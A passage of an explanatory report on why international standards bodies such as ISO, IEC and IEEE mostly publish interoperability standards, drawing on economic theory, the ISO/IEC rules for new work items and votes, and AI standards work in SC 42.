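# What determines the topics international standards bodies take up

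## What standards bodies are and what the question is

International standards bodies write rules for products and ways of working. Companies and governments in any country may adopt these rules. The main bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They have set the size of shipping containers, the numbering of credit cards and the way laptops connect to Wi-Fi. IEEE began a series of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, and ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017.

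A common view is that these bodies mostly publish standards that help products and suppliers work together, and seldom publish standards that bind companies to limit harm to others. In *Standards for AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Peter Cihon (2019) applied this view to AI and used it to make a forecast about the safety of advanced research. If the view is right, it matters why these bodies behave this way, because some possible reasons would apply fully to AI research, while others could weaken as the science matures or the law changes.

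### What a standard is

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, aimed at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". Consensus in these bodies does not require unanimity. The definition comes from Guide 2, a general vocabulary whose current edition, ISO/IEC (2004), they reconfirmed in February 2026. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, uses the same wording in its entry *standard* (2013).

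A note to the definition adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. A committee that follows the note has to wait until a field has results to consolidate, so one would expect few standards on young subjects, regardless of what companies in those fields wanted. The definition in an earlier edition, ISO (1976), also included the consensus or general approval "of all interests affected by it". The present definition of a standard no longer includes that phrase, so whose agreement counts depends on the separate definition of consensus and on the committees' own rules.

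Some international standards are product standards, which describe the thing sold. IEEE 802.11 sets out how devices make a Wi-Fi connection, and ISO 668 fixes the dimensions of shipping containers so that a container from one port fits the equipment at the next. Others are process standards, which describe how an organisation works, whatever it makes. Examples are ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management.

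ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, are similar in form but serve different people. ISO 9001 serves buyers, who want consistent quality from a supplier and can refuse to order without it. ISO 14001 is partly for people who live downstream of a factory, who are usually not its customers. Companies have still adopted ISO 14001 widely. Cihon reports more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, at a cost that can exceed $100,000 per facility. The voluntary system therefore does sometimes produce standards against harm, and the question is why it produces them less often than standards that serve buyers.

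### Who belongs and who votes

ISO is a non-governmental organisation whose members are national standards bodies, one for each of about 170 countries. Companies, ministries and campaign groups cannot join in their own right. Only full members vote. Correspondent members attend meetings as observers, and subscriber members, typically from smaller economies, follow the work but do not help write standards. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology and is organised the same way, with one national committee per country and one vote for each full member.

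In 1987 ISO and IEC created Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1) to coordinate their work on information technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025), the committee has published over 3,600 standards and has more than 500 in development, with about 4,500 experts working on them. It has 47 participating members, which vote, and 58 observing members, which can comment but not vote on what the committee takes up. Not all members attend meetings. For the May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members and one observing member, Peru.

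JTC 1's subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. It first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and both its chair and its secretariat are American. It has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and six published standards. ISO's current page for the committee lists 58 of its standards as contributing to the United Nations' development goals.

A company gets its view into SC 42 through the ISO or IEC member in its own country. ISO/IEC JTC 1 sends newcomers to that member with an invitation to "write the rules for global trade". In the United States the member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and a committee of INCITS, the American forum for information technology standards, prepares its position on AI. In April 2024, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants, along with the tractor maker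 John Deere and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. Any American materially affected by the work may join for a fee, which Cihon put at several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. The committee agrees on a position, and ANSI casts the one American vote. National bodies also appoint the experts who draft the text in working groups. Those experts often pay their own expenses, so the drafting tends to fall to people whose employers will cover the time and travel.

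Other organisations can attend as liaisons. SC 42's liaisons include IEEE, ITU, the European Commission, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI companies founded. (Cihon had urged the Partnership in 2019 to consider becoming a liaison.) A liaison at subcommittee level can propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts, but cannot vote. A consumer group can therefore propose a topic, but it needs national bodies to vote for it.

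The IEEE Standards Association, by contrast, is part of an engineers' professional society. Individuals or organisations vote in it, depending on the project, and countries do not. When Cihon wrote, anyone interested could join a working group in the IEEE's AI ethics series by contacting the group, but the IEEE's certification programme for AI ethics was open only to people whose organisations held an advanced corporate membership.

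ITU is a United Nations agency. Its member states hold the formal votes, and companies can join as sector members and help with drafting. It has looked at machine learning in telecommunications networks and at AI in health, but Cihon left it out of his analysis because its scope has historically been narrower.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow its standards. The requirement to comply most often comes from a customer. Multinational companies write standards into their suppliers' contracts, and governments do the same when they buy. In the US Department of Defense, according to Cihon, a project manager who chooses to use a standard cites it in the request for proposals, includes it in the contract and judges the contractor's work against it. Public buyers in the European Union must draw on European or international standards where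 these exist. Compliance can also help a company defend itself in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums.

National law is the more direct route. A regulation can cite a standard and make it compulsory, or nearly so. The European Commission, for instance, requests harmonised standards, and a product that meets one is presumed to meet the law that the standard supports. A company may comply another way, but it then has to prove that its product meets the law.

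Standards that serve purposes other than preventing harm can also be compulsory. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the International Civil Aviation Organization asked for a revised standard on how electronic passports store fingerprints and other biometric data, and the new version becomes mandatory from 2030. Its purpose is largely interoperability, since one country's border equipment has to read another country's passports. A legally required standard may therefore be one that its users would have wanted anyway.

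Trade law extends the reach of standards further. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, technical regulations are mandatory and standards are voluntary, but a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it if one exists or is nearly complete. The government may depart from the standard only where it would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's aim, for example because of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. If the regulation follows the standard and serves an aim such as safety or environmental protection, other members must presume, until someone shows otherwise, that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A code of practice annexed to the agreement places much the same duty to use international standards on national standards bodies when they write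 their own.

These duties are weaker in practice than they look. The agreement does not oblige a government to regulate anything, and governments rarely bring disputes under it. Cihon cites World Trade Organization figures from 2015 of about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes, and adds that members have resolved few such disputes successfully.

More important here, the agreement covers only products and "related processes and production methods", not services. A teaching text from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) explains that processes are included because the way a manufacturer makes a product can affect what the product is like. *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement*, an article on a dispute over seal products, treats the extent to which the agreement covers production methods as unsettled. Scholars also disagree about whether the agreement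 applies to digital goods with no physical form.

A rule about how a company trains a model that it sells might conceivably fall within the agreement, if both of those questions were answered in favor of including it. Basic research has no product for the process to relate to, and Cihon concludes that the agreement cannot help to spread standards on fundamental AI research. Pressure to adopt those standards would have to come from a contract, a national law or public opinion.

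### The claim and five explanations for it

Cihon's claim has two parts. The first is that most existing international standards from ISO/IEC and IEEE are product standards meant to make global supply chains more interoperable. For this he cites *The New Global Rulers*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, and gives no count of his own. JTC 1's business plan is consistent with this. It lists interoperability between suppliers first among the reasons information technology standards matter, and global supply chains second. Safe use appears only in the last item, beside productive use. But the order of the list reflects how the committee presents its purpose, and is only weak evidence of the mix of standards it publishes.

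The second part is Cihon's forecast about a process standard for the safety of basic research. He doubts that one will appear unless the AI community makes a "concerted effort" to produce it. Such a standard would be what he calls an enforced standard, which limits harm to others and so needs a law, a customer, an auditor or public pressure behind it. He contrasts this with a network standard, which companies follow without enforcement because doing so benefits them once others do.

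Cihon says that standards remote from ordinary market transactions are harder to encourage without external intervention. However, he calls for effort from "the AI community and external stakeholders", and by the AI community he means technical researchers, governance researchers and the organisations that develop AI. That includes the companies that would have to follow the standard, so his forecast does not imply that only outsiders can bring it about. What he has in mind is therefore broader than external pressure, which here means demand, or the threat of demand, from anyone other than those who would have to follow a standard.

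Suppose the leading AI companies wrote a safety standard for their own research with no legislator, customer, insurer or court in mind. This would fit Cihon's forecast, since it would take a concerted effort by the AI community, but it would count against the stronger view that such standards need pressure from outside the industry. Cihon's forecast is hard to refute because almost every standard has somebody working hard for it, so the stronger view is the better one to test.

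There are five candidate explanations for why standards bodies take up the topics they do, and more than one may be true:

1. Companies support standards that pay them to follow and neglect those whose benefits go mainly to other people.
2. The rules for starting a standard favour some topics over others, whatever the members would like to see.
3. The people who attend the meetings bring the problems of their employers with them, and those who bear the harm are seldom there.
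4. Committees can standardise only what experts have more or less settled, and much of the knowledge about AI safety is still in dispute.
5. Standards against harm appear where a law, or the prospect of one, creates a use for them.

Theory is mostly useful for understanding incentives, because it can be used to predict which standards companies would write if left alone. The bodies' rule books set out what a proposer has to show. Counts of their programmes show the results, but they do not distinguish topics that failed from topics that nobody proposed. Surveys and interviews are the main source on attendance and on the reasons people give for taking part. The histories of particular standards meant to prevent harm show whether the law or the technical knowledge came first. AI offers a rough comparison on the role of law, because some AI standards have legislation behind them and others do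 not. The 2026 record on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) is the most direct evidence on Cihon's 2019 forecast.

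## Theory: which standards companies will write unprompted

Economists and political scientists who study standards usually start from what a company gains or loses by following one, then work out which standards companies would follow if nobody outside the industry took an interest. Their models leave out a great deal and don't show which topics a committee has taken up, but researchers can use them to ask how much outside pressure other standards would need and who would have to apply it.

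### Four problems that standards solve

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, sorted standards by two distinctions. The first is between two kinds of incentives. In a coordination game, everybody wants to do what everybody else does, and the only difficulty is settling on what that should be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by leaving the effort to the rest, although all would be better off if all made it. Pollution is a common example. The second distinction is between effects on others that arise from physical or technical activity and those that arise from government policymaking.

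Together these distinctions give four problems, which Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* illustrates. The first is technical connection. A train, for example, cannot use a line whose pieces of track have different gauges. The second is making transactions easier. Standard contracts and procedures save organisations from bargaining over every term, as do the licences under which open-source developers share AI models and datasets. The third is physical harm to others, such as pollution, which a standard can address by setting out safeguards. The fourth is that one country's policy can affect companies in another, as when firms follow European Union rules even in their business outside the Union. A common standard helps make different countries' rules compatible.

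According to Roberts and Ziosi, companies need little encouragement to write interoperability standards, which let different products work together, but they typically need a regulatory, reputational or commercial incentive to write standards that protect against physical harm. They also found comparatively little demand for technical interoperability standards in advanced AI, because one company's system seldom has to work with another's.

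It is harder to predict whether companies will write standards for policy problems, such as safety, unprompted. A company that sells in thirty countries would rather meet one set of safety rules than thirty, so it may support an international standard for reasons that have little to do with safety. This motive exists only if several countries already regulate the subject or seem likely to.

### Network and enforced, product and process

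Cihon kept the distinction about incentives and added a second one, between standards for products and standards for processes. The table below gives one of his examples for each of the four combinations.

| | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Network standard** | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced standard** | CE marking, for safety, health and environmental requirements on goods sold in the European Economic Area | Functional safety of road vehicles (ISO 26262) |

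In either row, companies may need an institution to help them agree on a standard, but they need one to keep the agreement going only in the bottom row. National regulators penalise violations of the CE rules, and carmakers follow ISO 26262 to meet safety regulations and import criteria.

Standards in both rows can involve auditors, since companies also pay for certificates under network standards to show buyers that they are worth dealing with. It is not always clear which row a standard belongs in. Cihon puts ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, in the network row, while Roberts and Ziosi list it among the standards against physical harm. Both choices are defensible, since a data breach hurts both the company that suffers it and the people whose data it held. Many standards benefit both their adopters and other people, and whether a company follows one unprompted depends on its share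 of the benefit.

### Two games

Suppose two firms make devices that exchange data, and each must choose format X or format Y. Each gains 3 if the formats match and nothing otherwise. In the table, Firm A's gain comes first.

| | Firm B chooses X | Firm B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A chooses X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both firms use X, a firm that switches to Y on its own sees its gain drop from 3 to 0. It would switch only if someone paid it more than 3, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. At the start, though, neither firm knows what the other will do. If each tossed a coin, they would match half the time, and each would gain 1.5 on average. Meeting to settle on one format raises this to 3, so each firm would pay up to 1.5 to hold the meeting.

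Suppose three labs do similar research, and each can take a precaution that makes an accident less likely. Taking the precaution costs a lab 2 and gives each of the three labs a benefit of 1.

| Other labs that take the precaution | This lab's result if it takes it | This lab's result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

A lab is better off by 1 if it skips the precaution, whatever the others do. All three labs reason this way, so each ends with 0. If all three had taken the precaution, each would have gained 1. Writing the precaution into a standard does not change these figures, because a lab that agrees to the text and then quietly ignores it still gets 2 instead of 1 if the others comply.

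The table does not include the public. If each precaution also spared the neighbours a loss of 50, every number would stay the same, unless the neighbours could reward or punish the labs.

Because the gap is 1 in every row, a reward or penalty of more than 1 is enough to make taking the precaution the better choice. If a customer pays a premium of 1.5 to any lab that takes the precaution, the lab's results from taking it rise to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, compared with 0, 1 and 2 from doing nothing. A fine of 1.5 for doing nothing has the same effect. It lowers the results of doing nothing to −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, compared with −1, 0 and 1 from taking the precaution without a premium.

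If all three labs comply, the premium costs customers 4.5, so they must care at least that much about how the labs work. A fine costs very little if the labs believe it will be enforced, because they comply and nobody has to pay it, but someone has to inspect them. If inspectors catch only one lapse in four, the fine must exceed 4 to have the same effect. This matters for research because it is difficult to watch from outside, and Cihon remarks that standards on the safety of advanced research would benefit from new kinds of monitoring.

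Labs that deal with one another for years might keep to a safety standard without a fine or a premium. Suppose each of three labs takes the precaution as long as the other two do, and all three stop for good once anyone cheats. A lab that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so a lab complies if it values each year's gains at more than half those of the year before. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a safety standard without outside backing. The arrangement works only if the labs can see what the others do. It also relies on a slightly odd threat, since a lab that feared an accident would have to drop its own precautions to punish another.

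### Who pays for the draft

Companies decide separately whether to follow a standard and whether to propose one. Proposing one means paying people to write a draft, attend meetings and answer comments, so a topic needs a sponsor who expects a return on that money.

Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, considered how much each party gains from having any common standard and how much it cares which one the group picks. Agreement is easiest when everybody gains a lot and nobody cares much about the choice. The early American car industry was close to this. Its many manufacturers used incompatible parts, all stood to gain from standardisation, and many paid to take part. Standardisation became less valuable to the manufacturers after the industry consolidated.

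A standard that every company wants can still fail for lack of a sponsor. Suppose a shared vocabulary would save each of 100 companies 0.1, and the draft costs 1 to write. Together the companies would save 10, but any company that paid for the draft alone would lose 0.9. Besen and Saloner expect this result in fragmented industries and where the benefit goes to the public at large. They give weights, measures and timekeeping as examples, and think such standards are likely to need a government. The exception is when one company is large enough to profit even after paying the full cost, and the smaller companies then benefit without paying.

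Their analysis deals with compatibility, but it applies more strongly to safety, where a sponsor also has to worry about whether anyone will follow the finished text. Take the three labs again and let the draft cost 0.5. With no fine or premium, the sponsor spends 0.5 on a document that all three labs will ignore. If a regulator will fine labs that depart from an agreed standard, all three will comply once one exists. Each then gains 1, so the lab that paid for the draft nets 0.5. A law can therefore give a company a reason to sponsor a standard as well as to follow one. A company that will have to comply also has a reason to want a say in what the standard requires.

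### When firms want different formats

Even interoperability standards can meet resistance, because some firms prefer to have no common standard. Besen and Saloner report that IBM would not accept the specifications for COBOL-60, a common business programming language, because a shared language would have exposed the company to competition. When firms gain little from a common standard and a lot from their own, stalemate is the most likely outcome, and delegates may stall meetings by introducing one new proposal after another.

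Perhaps more often, firms want a standard but disagree about which one. In this version of the first game, Firm A gains 4 and Firm B gains 2 if both use X, and the reverse if both use Y. Both firms still do better by matching than by not matching, and once they match, neither will leave. But each gains an extra 2 if its preferred standard is chosen. If each meeting costs a firm 0.25, it could hold out for eight meetings before their cost cancelled that extra gain.

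Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways for firms to reach a common standard. They can negotiate in a committee before committing, or one firm can commit in the market and leave the others to choose whether to follow. They found that the committee is slower but more likely to end in agreement, and that it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms talk but can also go ahead on their own, does better still. In their committee, each side waits for the other to give in, which economists call a war of attrition. Waiting may do some good if firms with better technology hold out longer, but Farrell and Simcoe (2009) showed that immediately picking a proposal at random can sometimes work better. They also found that a neutral participant with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both.

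There is evidence that these quarrels delay standards. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the work done between 1993 and 2003 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He measured how commercial each committee was by its share of private-sector participants, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The committees also published documents that did not need endorsement as standards, and he used the time these took as a baseline for ordinary delay. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the making of a standard. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, adding roughly eight months to a typical standard. Not all of the delay is waste, since technology improves while people argue. A general backlog is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because it would have delayed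 the unendorsed documents too.

Firms can also reach compatibility without a standards body. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list three other routes: each firm adopts a technology separately, all follow a leader, or they use converters between formats. A missing interoperability standard may therefore mean that firms are deadlocked, or that one company's format has already won. The incentive theory predicts more network standards than enforced ones, but it does not imply that committees will produce every useful network standard.

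### Distance from a sale

The three labs help explain Cihon's point that standards far removed from market transactions are hard to encourage. The premium has to come from a buyer who knows what the lab did.

Buyers can check compliance with some standards more easily than others. Anyone can test whether a laptop connects to a Wi-Fi network, and can return one that doesn't. A buyer of car parts cannot easily test the supplier's quality management, but poor management shows up in bad parts, and the buyer can ask for a certificate. The supplier's treatment of a nearby river does not show up in the parts, so the buyer will ask about it only if its customers, a regulator or its own conscience gives it a reason to.

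Companies have the least reason to write standards for research inside a lab. An experiment may never lead to a product, and if it does, the product may not be sold for years and may work equally well whether the lab was careful or reckless. The people at risk from a careless experiment can't put pressure on the lab by refusing to buy from it, and trade law does not cover basic research. Cihon found many precedents for standards on AI products and how companies develop them, but none for standards on how to conduct fundamental research. He thinks new research standards could borrow from the functional safety standards that already apply to nuclear reactor software and the development of self-driving cars.

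Distance can change, however. A company that runs a research lab usually sells products too, and a large customer could refuse to buy them unless the lab met certain conditions. Roberts and Ziosi describe industries in which a few dominant buyers have changed their suppliers' behaviour by demanding certificates. They doubt that this would work as well for AI, because companies in many sectors use the same models and no small group of buyers has comparable power. A government that bought a lot from one lab might have more influence over it.

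### Reasons to write a safety standard anyway

Companies sometimes restrain themselves more than the law requires, although the account so far assumes that they avoid the cost of safety unless somebody makes them pay it. Scholars have proposed several reasons for this restraint.

The most developed of these theories concerns reputation. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a book on companies that go beyond environmental law, Prakash and Potoski start from the same problem as the three labs, where each party acts sensibly for itself and the result harms everyone. Their answer is a kind of club, a voluntary programme with known rules that gives its members a brand. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, argue that some companies would pay to be cleaner if they got credit for it, and that some customers, investors and regulators would like to give that credit but cannot tell which companies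 deserve it. The brand solves this problem. Economists call it a club good because outsiders cannot use it and one member's use does not diminish another's. Prakash and Potoski's best-known case is ISO 14001.

For the three labs, the brand would have to be worth more than 1 to each member. That is hard to arrange. Strict rules make the brand more valuable but put companies off joining, and if every company joins, the brand no longer marks out the careful ones. Members may also join and then ignore the rules, so the club needs audits, public disclosure or penalties. The audience also has to reward companies for being members. Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Hainmueller and Hiscox in which women were more likely to buy clothes when they learned that the makers belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men, or on shoppers in outlet stores.

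Club theory shows that a standard against harm can spread without a law when outsiders reward the companies that adopt it. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an earlier article by Potoski and Prakash, names consumers, stockholders, a plant's neighbours and environmental groups as the people who supply this reward. All except perhaps the stockholders put external pressure on a company, though by rewarding it rather than fining it. A lab whose research nobody outside can see, and whose customers do not ask about it, would get little reward for adopting such a standard.

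Limiting liability is a simpler motive. Suppose a lab faces a one-in-ten chance of a claim for 20, an expected cost of 2. If following a recognised standard halves the chance that the claim succeeds, it saves the lab 1, just enough to make the lab indifferent about taking the precaution. A slightly larger claim would make the precaution worthwhile. The saving exists only because courts award damages or insurers adjust their prices, so this motive too comes from outside the lab. Cihon's evidence for it is thin, consisting of a master's thesis he co-wrote on cybersecurity certification and a proposal to reduce liability for certified AI.

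A company may also want a standard because it would hurt its competitors more. If one of the three labs can take the precaution for 0.5 instead of 2, it will do so without a standard, but it would still like the others to be made to spend 2. Cihon's example is the chemical company DuPont, which lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after American regulation had already restricted DuPont, so that its foreign competitors would face similar rules. DuPont's strategy relied on a law and then a treaty. Rivals can ignore a voluntary standard, so a company with this motive needs a government or a large customer to impose it.

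Companies may also write standards in the hope of forestalling a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* by assuming that political action takes effort from consumers. If a law would be worth 5 to consumers and campaigning for it would take effort they value at 3, they will campaign. But if the industry first adopts voluntary measures worth slightly more than 2 to them, the law would add less than 3, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. The industry avoids the stricter rules, and consumers are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, because they are spared the effort.

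Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation was greater. They measured this threat by membership of conservation groups, but members also buy products, complain to newspapers and sue, so the reductions may partly reflect those pressures.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this more directly, through experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental law, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured what people wanted, and legislators may have other reasons to act. Still, the result suggests why an industry might prefer a common standard to separate promises, though this motive disappears when there is no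 prospect of a law. The result also suggests that the standard may be weak, since the industry has no reason to offer more than it takes to end demand for a law.

Potoski and Prakash accept that forestalling happens but point out that it cannot explain why campaign groups set up their own programmes. In forestry, groups including Greenpeace and the Rainforest Alliance sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council because they thought government protection was inadequate. The pressure on companies came from the council's rules, and the industry responded with rival schemes.

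Two motives could work without outside pressure. One is professional conviction. Potoski and Prakash describe a school of thought in which companies in the same field teach one another good practice and come to see it as the right way to behave. If a lab's own researchers care enough about a precaution that ignoring it would cost the lab more than 1 in resignations and lost goodwill, the lab will take it without a fine or a premium. This pressure is not external, because the researchers would have to follow the standard themselves. Whether such norms are strong enough to stop companies from cutting corners is an empirical question, as Potoski and Prakash say.

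The other way out is fear of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, but it is limited because the three-lab game already includes it. Each precaution benefits every lab, and each lab still prefers to leave it to the others. Fear alone is enough only for a lab with an unusually large stake. A lab that would gain 2.5 from its own precaution will pay the 2 it costs whatever the others do, and may also pay for a draft standard if it expects them to follow. Potoski and Prakash find this pattern in the chemical and forestry industries, where the companies with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation took the lead. Those companies feared, in part, how the public and legislators would react, whereas losing its own staff or equipment would hurt a lab however anyone reacted.

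An industry can also create its own penalty for non-compliance. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, requires its members to take part in Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. A company will comply to keep its membership if the association's lobbying and publicity are worth more to it than the net cost of the precautions. ISO and IEC cannot put the same pressure on companies, because companies are not their members. An industry that wanted to regulate itself would therefore have reason to write its rules in an association it controls, and might never bring them to an international standards body.

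## Rule books: how a topic becomes a project

A company that wants an international standard still has to persuade a committee to start work on one. ISO and IEC set out the procedure in their *Directives, Part 1*. The current edition, the 21st (ISO/IEC, 2026), came out on 1 July and took effect on 5 October. It replaces the supplement to the rules that JTC 1 had used until then, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 announced in its *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), so SC 42 now follows the same procedure as every other committee. The three AI proposals discussed below all went to ballot under the old rules.

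### Who may propose, and what they have to show

A standard begins with a new work item proposal, a form on which the committee's members vote. Where a committee already covers the field, the proposal can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee or an outside organisation with the fullest type of liaison, called category A. The board that oversees technical work, its advisory groups and the secretaries-general of ISO and IEC can also submit one. Companies, ministries and campaign groups cannot, so they need somebody on the list to act for them. SC 42 had 23 category A liaisons in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Committees must consider requests from outside ISO and IEC, but they need not accept them. (The European Commission sends its formal requests for standards to European bodies instead.)

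The proposer defines the scope, lists related standards and regulations, and explains how the new work would differ from them. The proposer also states on the form which groups the standard would affect and how. The proposal must include a draft, or at least an outline, and name a project leader. Since October, the proposer must also show how the topic fits the committee's business plan and assess whether it affects men and women differently (Rossi, 2026, *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*).

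The central requirement is "a substantial case for the market relevance of the proposal". ISO and IEC suggest many kinds of evidence, and the proposer may choose among them. A proposer can estimate sales of the standard itself, describe the trade barriers it would remove, or compare the cost of writing it with the economic benefit to businesses worldwide. The proposer can also cite benefits to society or the environment, or use in regulation. A standard to protect the public can therefore qualify if the proposer can show that somebody needs it enough to use it.

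Other rules favour trade more openly. Committees must give the highest priority to projects that the technical management board recognises as having a significant effect on international trade. The proposer should also list countries outside the committee if the subject matters to "their national commercial interests", but there is no similar request to list the countries whose people are most exposed to a harm.

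Before any work starts, ISO and IEC want a clear indication that enough interested parties will supply staff and funds and take an active part. This is the condition most likely to stop a safety standard. It makes the lack of a sponsor, the problem Besen and Saloner describe, a formal obstacle as well.

### Arguing the need for guidance on generative AI

*Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal form from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, shows how proposers handle these requirements. It proposed document 25568, on the risks of AI that produces text, images and other content. The proposed project leader, Qing An, had an Alibaba email address.

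Many of the risks on the form fall on people other than the buyer. These include easier access to malware and to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The form lists a benefit beside most of the risks, such as higher productivity for researchers from the same access to knowledge.

The main argument for a new document is that older ones have gaps. The form explains how the new work would relate to each of 16 existing standards and drafts. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, does not cover the sources of risk particular to generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI, has no controls for them. No existing standard sets out who is responsible for which risk, and according to the form, it is inefficient to hold an organisation responsible at a stage where it cannot control the risk. Companies that build models and those that build products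 on top of them have a commercial interest in how this responsibility is divided.

The entries on affected groups also focus on the market. Large companies would gain public trust and market acceptance, and small ones could sell services such as evaluation and auditing. Consumers would understand the technology better and so trust it more. The form contains no estimate of how much harm the guidance would prevent.

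The proposal passed and was in the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 work programme by September 2025. This shows that a standard about harm to others can pass the market relevance test. But this one only offers guidance, which companies can ignore, so they have less reason to resist it.

### Counting the votes

Participating members have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot after consulting the secretariat and the proposer. To pass, a proposal needs at least two-thirds of the votes counted, and at least five of the countries in favour must each name experts to work on the project (four in committees with 16 or fewer participating members). Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against without a written reason. The secretariat may not judge whether a reason is good.

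SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025. Here are four ways in which they might vote.

| Ballot | In favour | Against, with a reason | Against, no reason | Abstain | Share in favour of votes counted | Supporters naming experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 26 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 65% | 6 | Fails |
| **B** | 26 | 12 | 2 | 9 | 68% | 6 | Passes |
| **C** | 40 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 100% | 4 | Fails |
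| **D** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 42 | 71% | 5 | Passes |

In ballot A, 40 votes count and the proposal needs 27 in favour, but it gets 26 and fails. In ballot B, two of the opponents give no reason, so their votes are not counted. That leaves 38 votes, and 26 in favour is enough to pass. If abstentions counted as votes against, ballot B would fall well short, with 26 votes in favour out of 47.

Nobody opposes the proposal in ballot C, but it fails because only four of its 40 supporters offer experts. The proposer then has two weeks to ask for a further four-week ballot, in which the proposal would pass if one more supporter offered an expert. Ballot D is extreme but valid. The rules for proposals set no minimum turnout, so five keen countries can start a project even when 42 others have no view on it.

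National bodies are likely to abstain on unfamiliar topics. A participating member that does not vote risks losing its status, and ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack experts or an agreed national position. Abstentions therefore help a proposer with five committed countries more than one with broad but weak support.

Finding five countries for a project can be hard even for SC 42, which has more than 800 experts. If all 61 of its active projects needed five countries each, that would average only about six commitments per participating member (305 in total). But experts who volunteer don't always do the work. BIS, the Indian national body, checked its list of experts for SC 42 and found several who had said they would contribute to particular projects and had then given no further response. Expertise in the safety of advanced research is probably concentrated in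 a few countries, which would make five harder to find. ISO and IEC let a committee ask the technical management board to accept fewer if it can document that very few of its members have the knowledge.

A project can go ahead even when large countries oppose it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record six decisions to launch ballots on new proposals, each on the recommendation of a working group. The United Kingdom and the United States each objected to four of the six. Both countries, along with Australia and Germany, objected to a proposal on the quality of generative AI's output, and four other countries abstained. SC 42 had nevertheless added the topic to its programme by the following September. All six proposed project leaders came from Asia, three of them from India. American AI companies may have much influence elsewhere, but a company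 trying to keep a topic out of SC 42 through ANSI would have only one of 49 votes.

A finished text is easier to block than a proposal. National bodies vote on the full draft, and it fails if more than a quarter of all the votes are negative, even if two-thirds of the participating members approve. Before that vote, the committee has to reach consensus, which means that no "important part of the concerned interests" keeps opposing the draft on a substantial issue. The committee's leaders decide case by case whose interests are concerned. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they can go ahead if they fail. This stage therefore doesn't guarantee a say to the people a standard would protect or a veto to the companies that would bear its cost.

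### Two proposals on language models

A committee can also take up a topic before it is ready for a ballot by registering a preliminary work item, which BIS describes in a guide for Indian experts as a study that may lead to a proposal. Registration requires only a simple majority, and no country has to commit experts. ISO and IEC intend this stage partly for emerging technologies that are too immature for target dates. They also let committees publish a technical specification, a less settled kind of document than a full standard, on a subject still under development.

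A topic can run out of time once it enters the process. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC cancel a preliminary item that has not become a proposal within 24 months. An accepted project must reach the approval stage within 36 months, though a project for a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. A research field that needed a decade to settle its methods would have to restart the process more than once.

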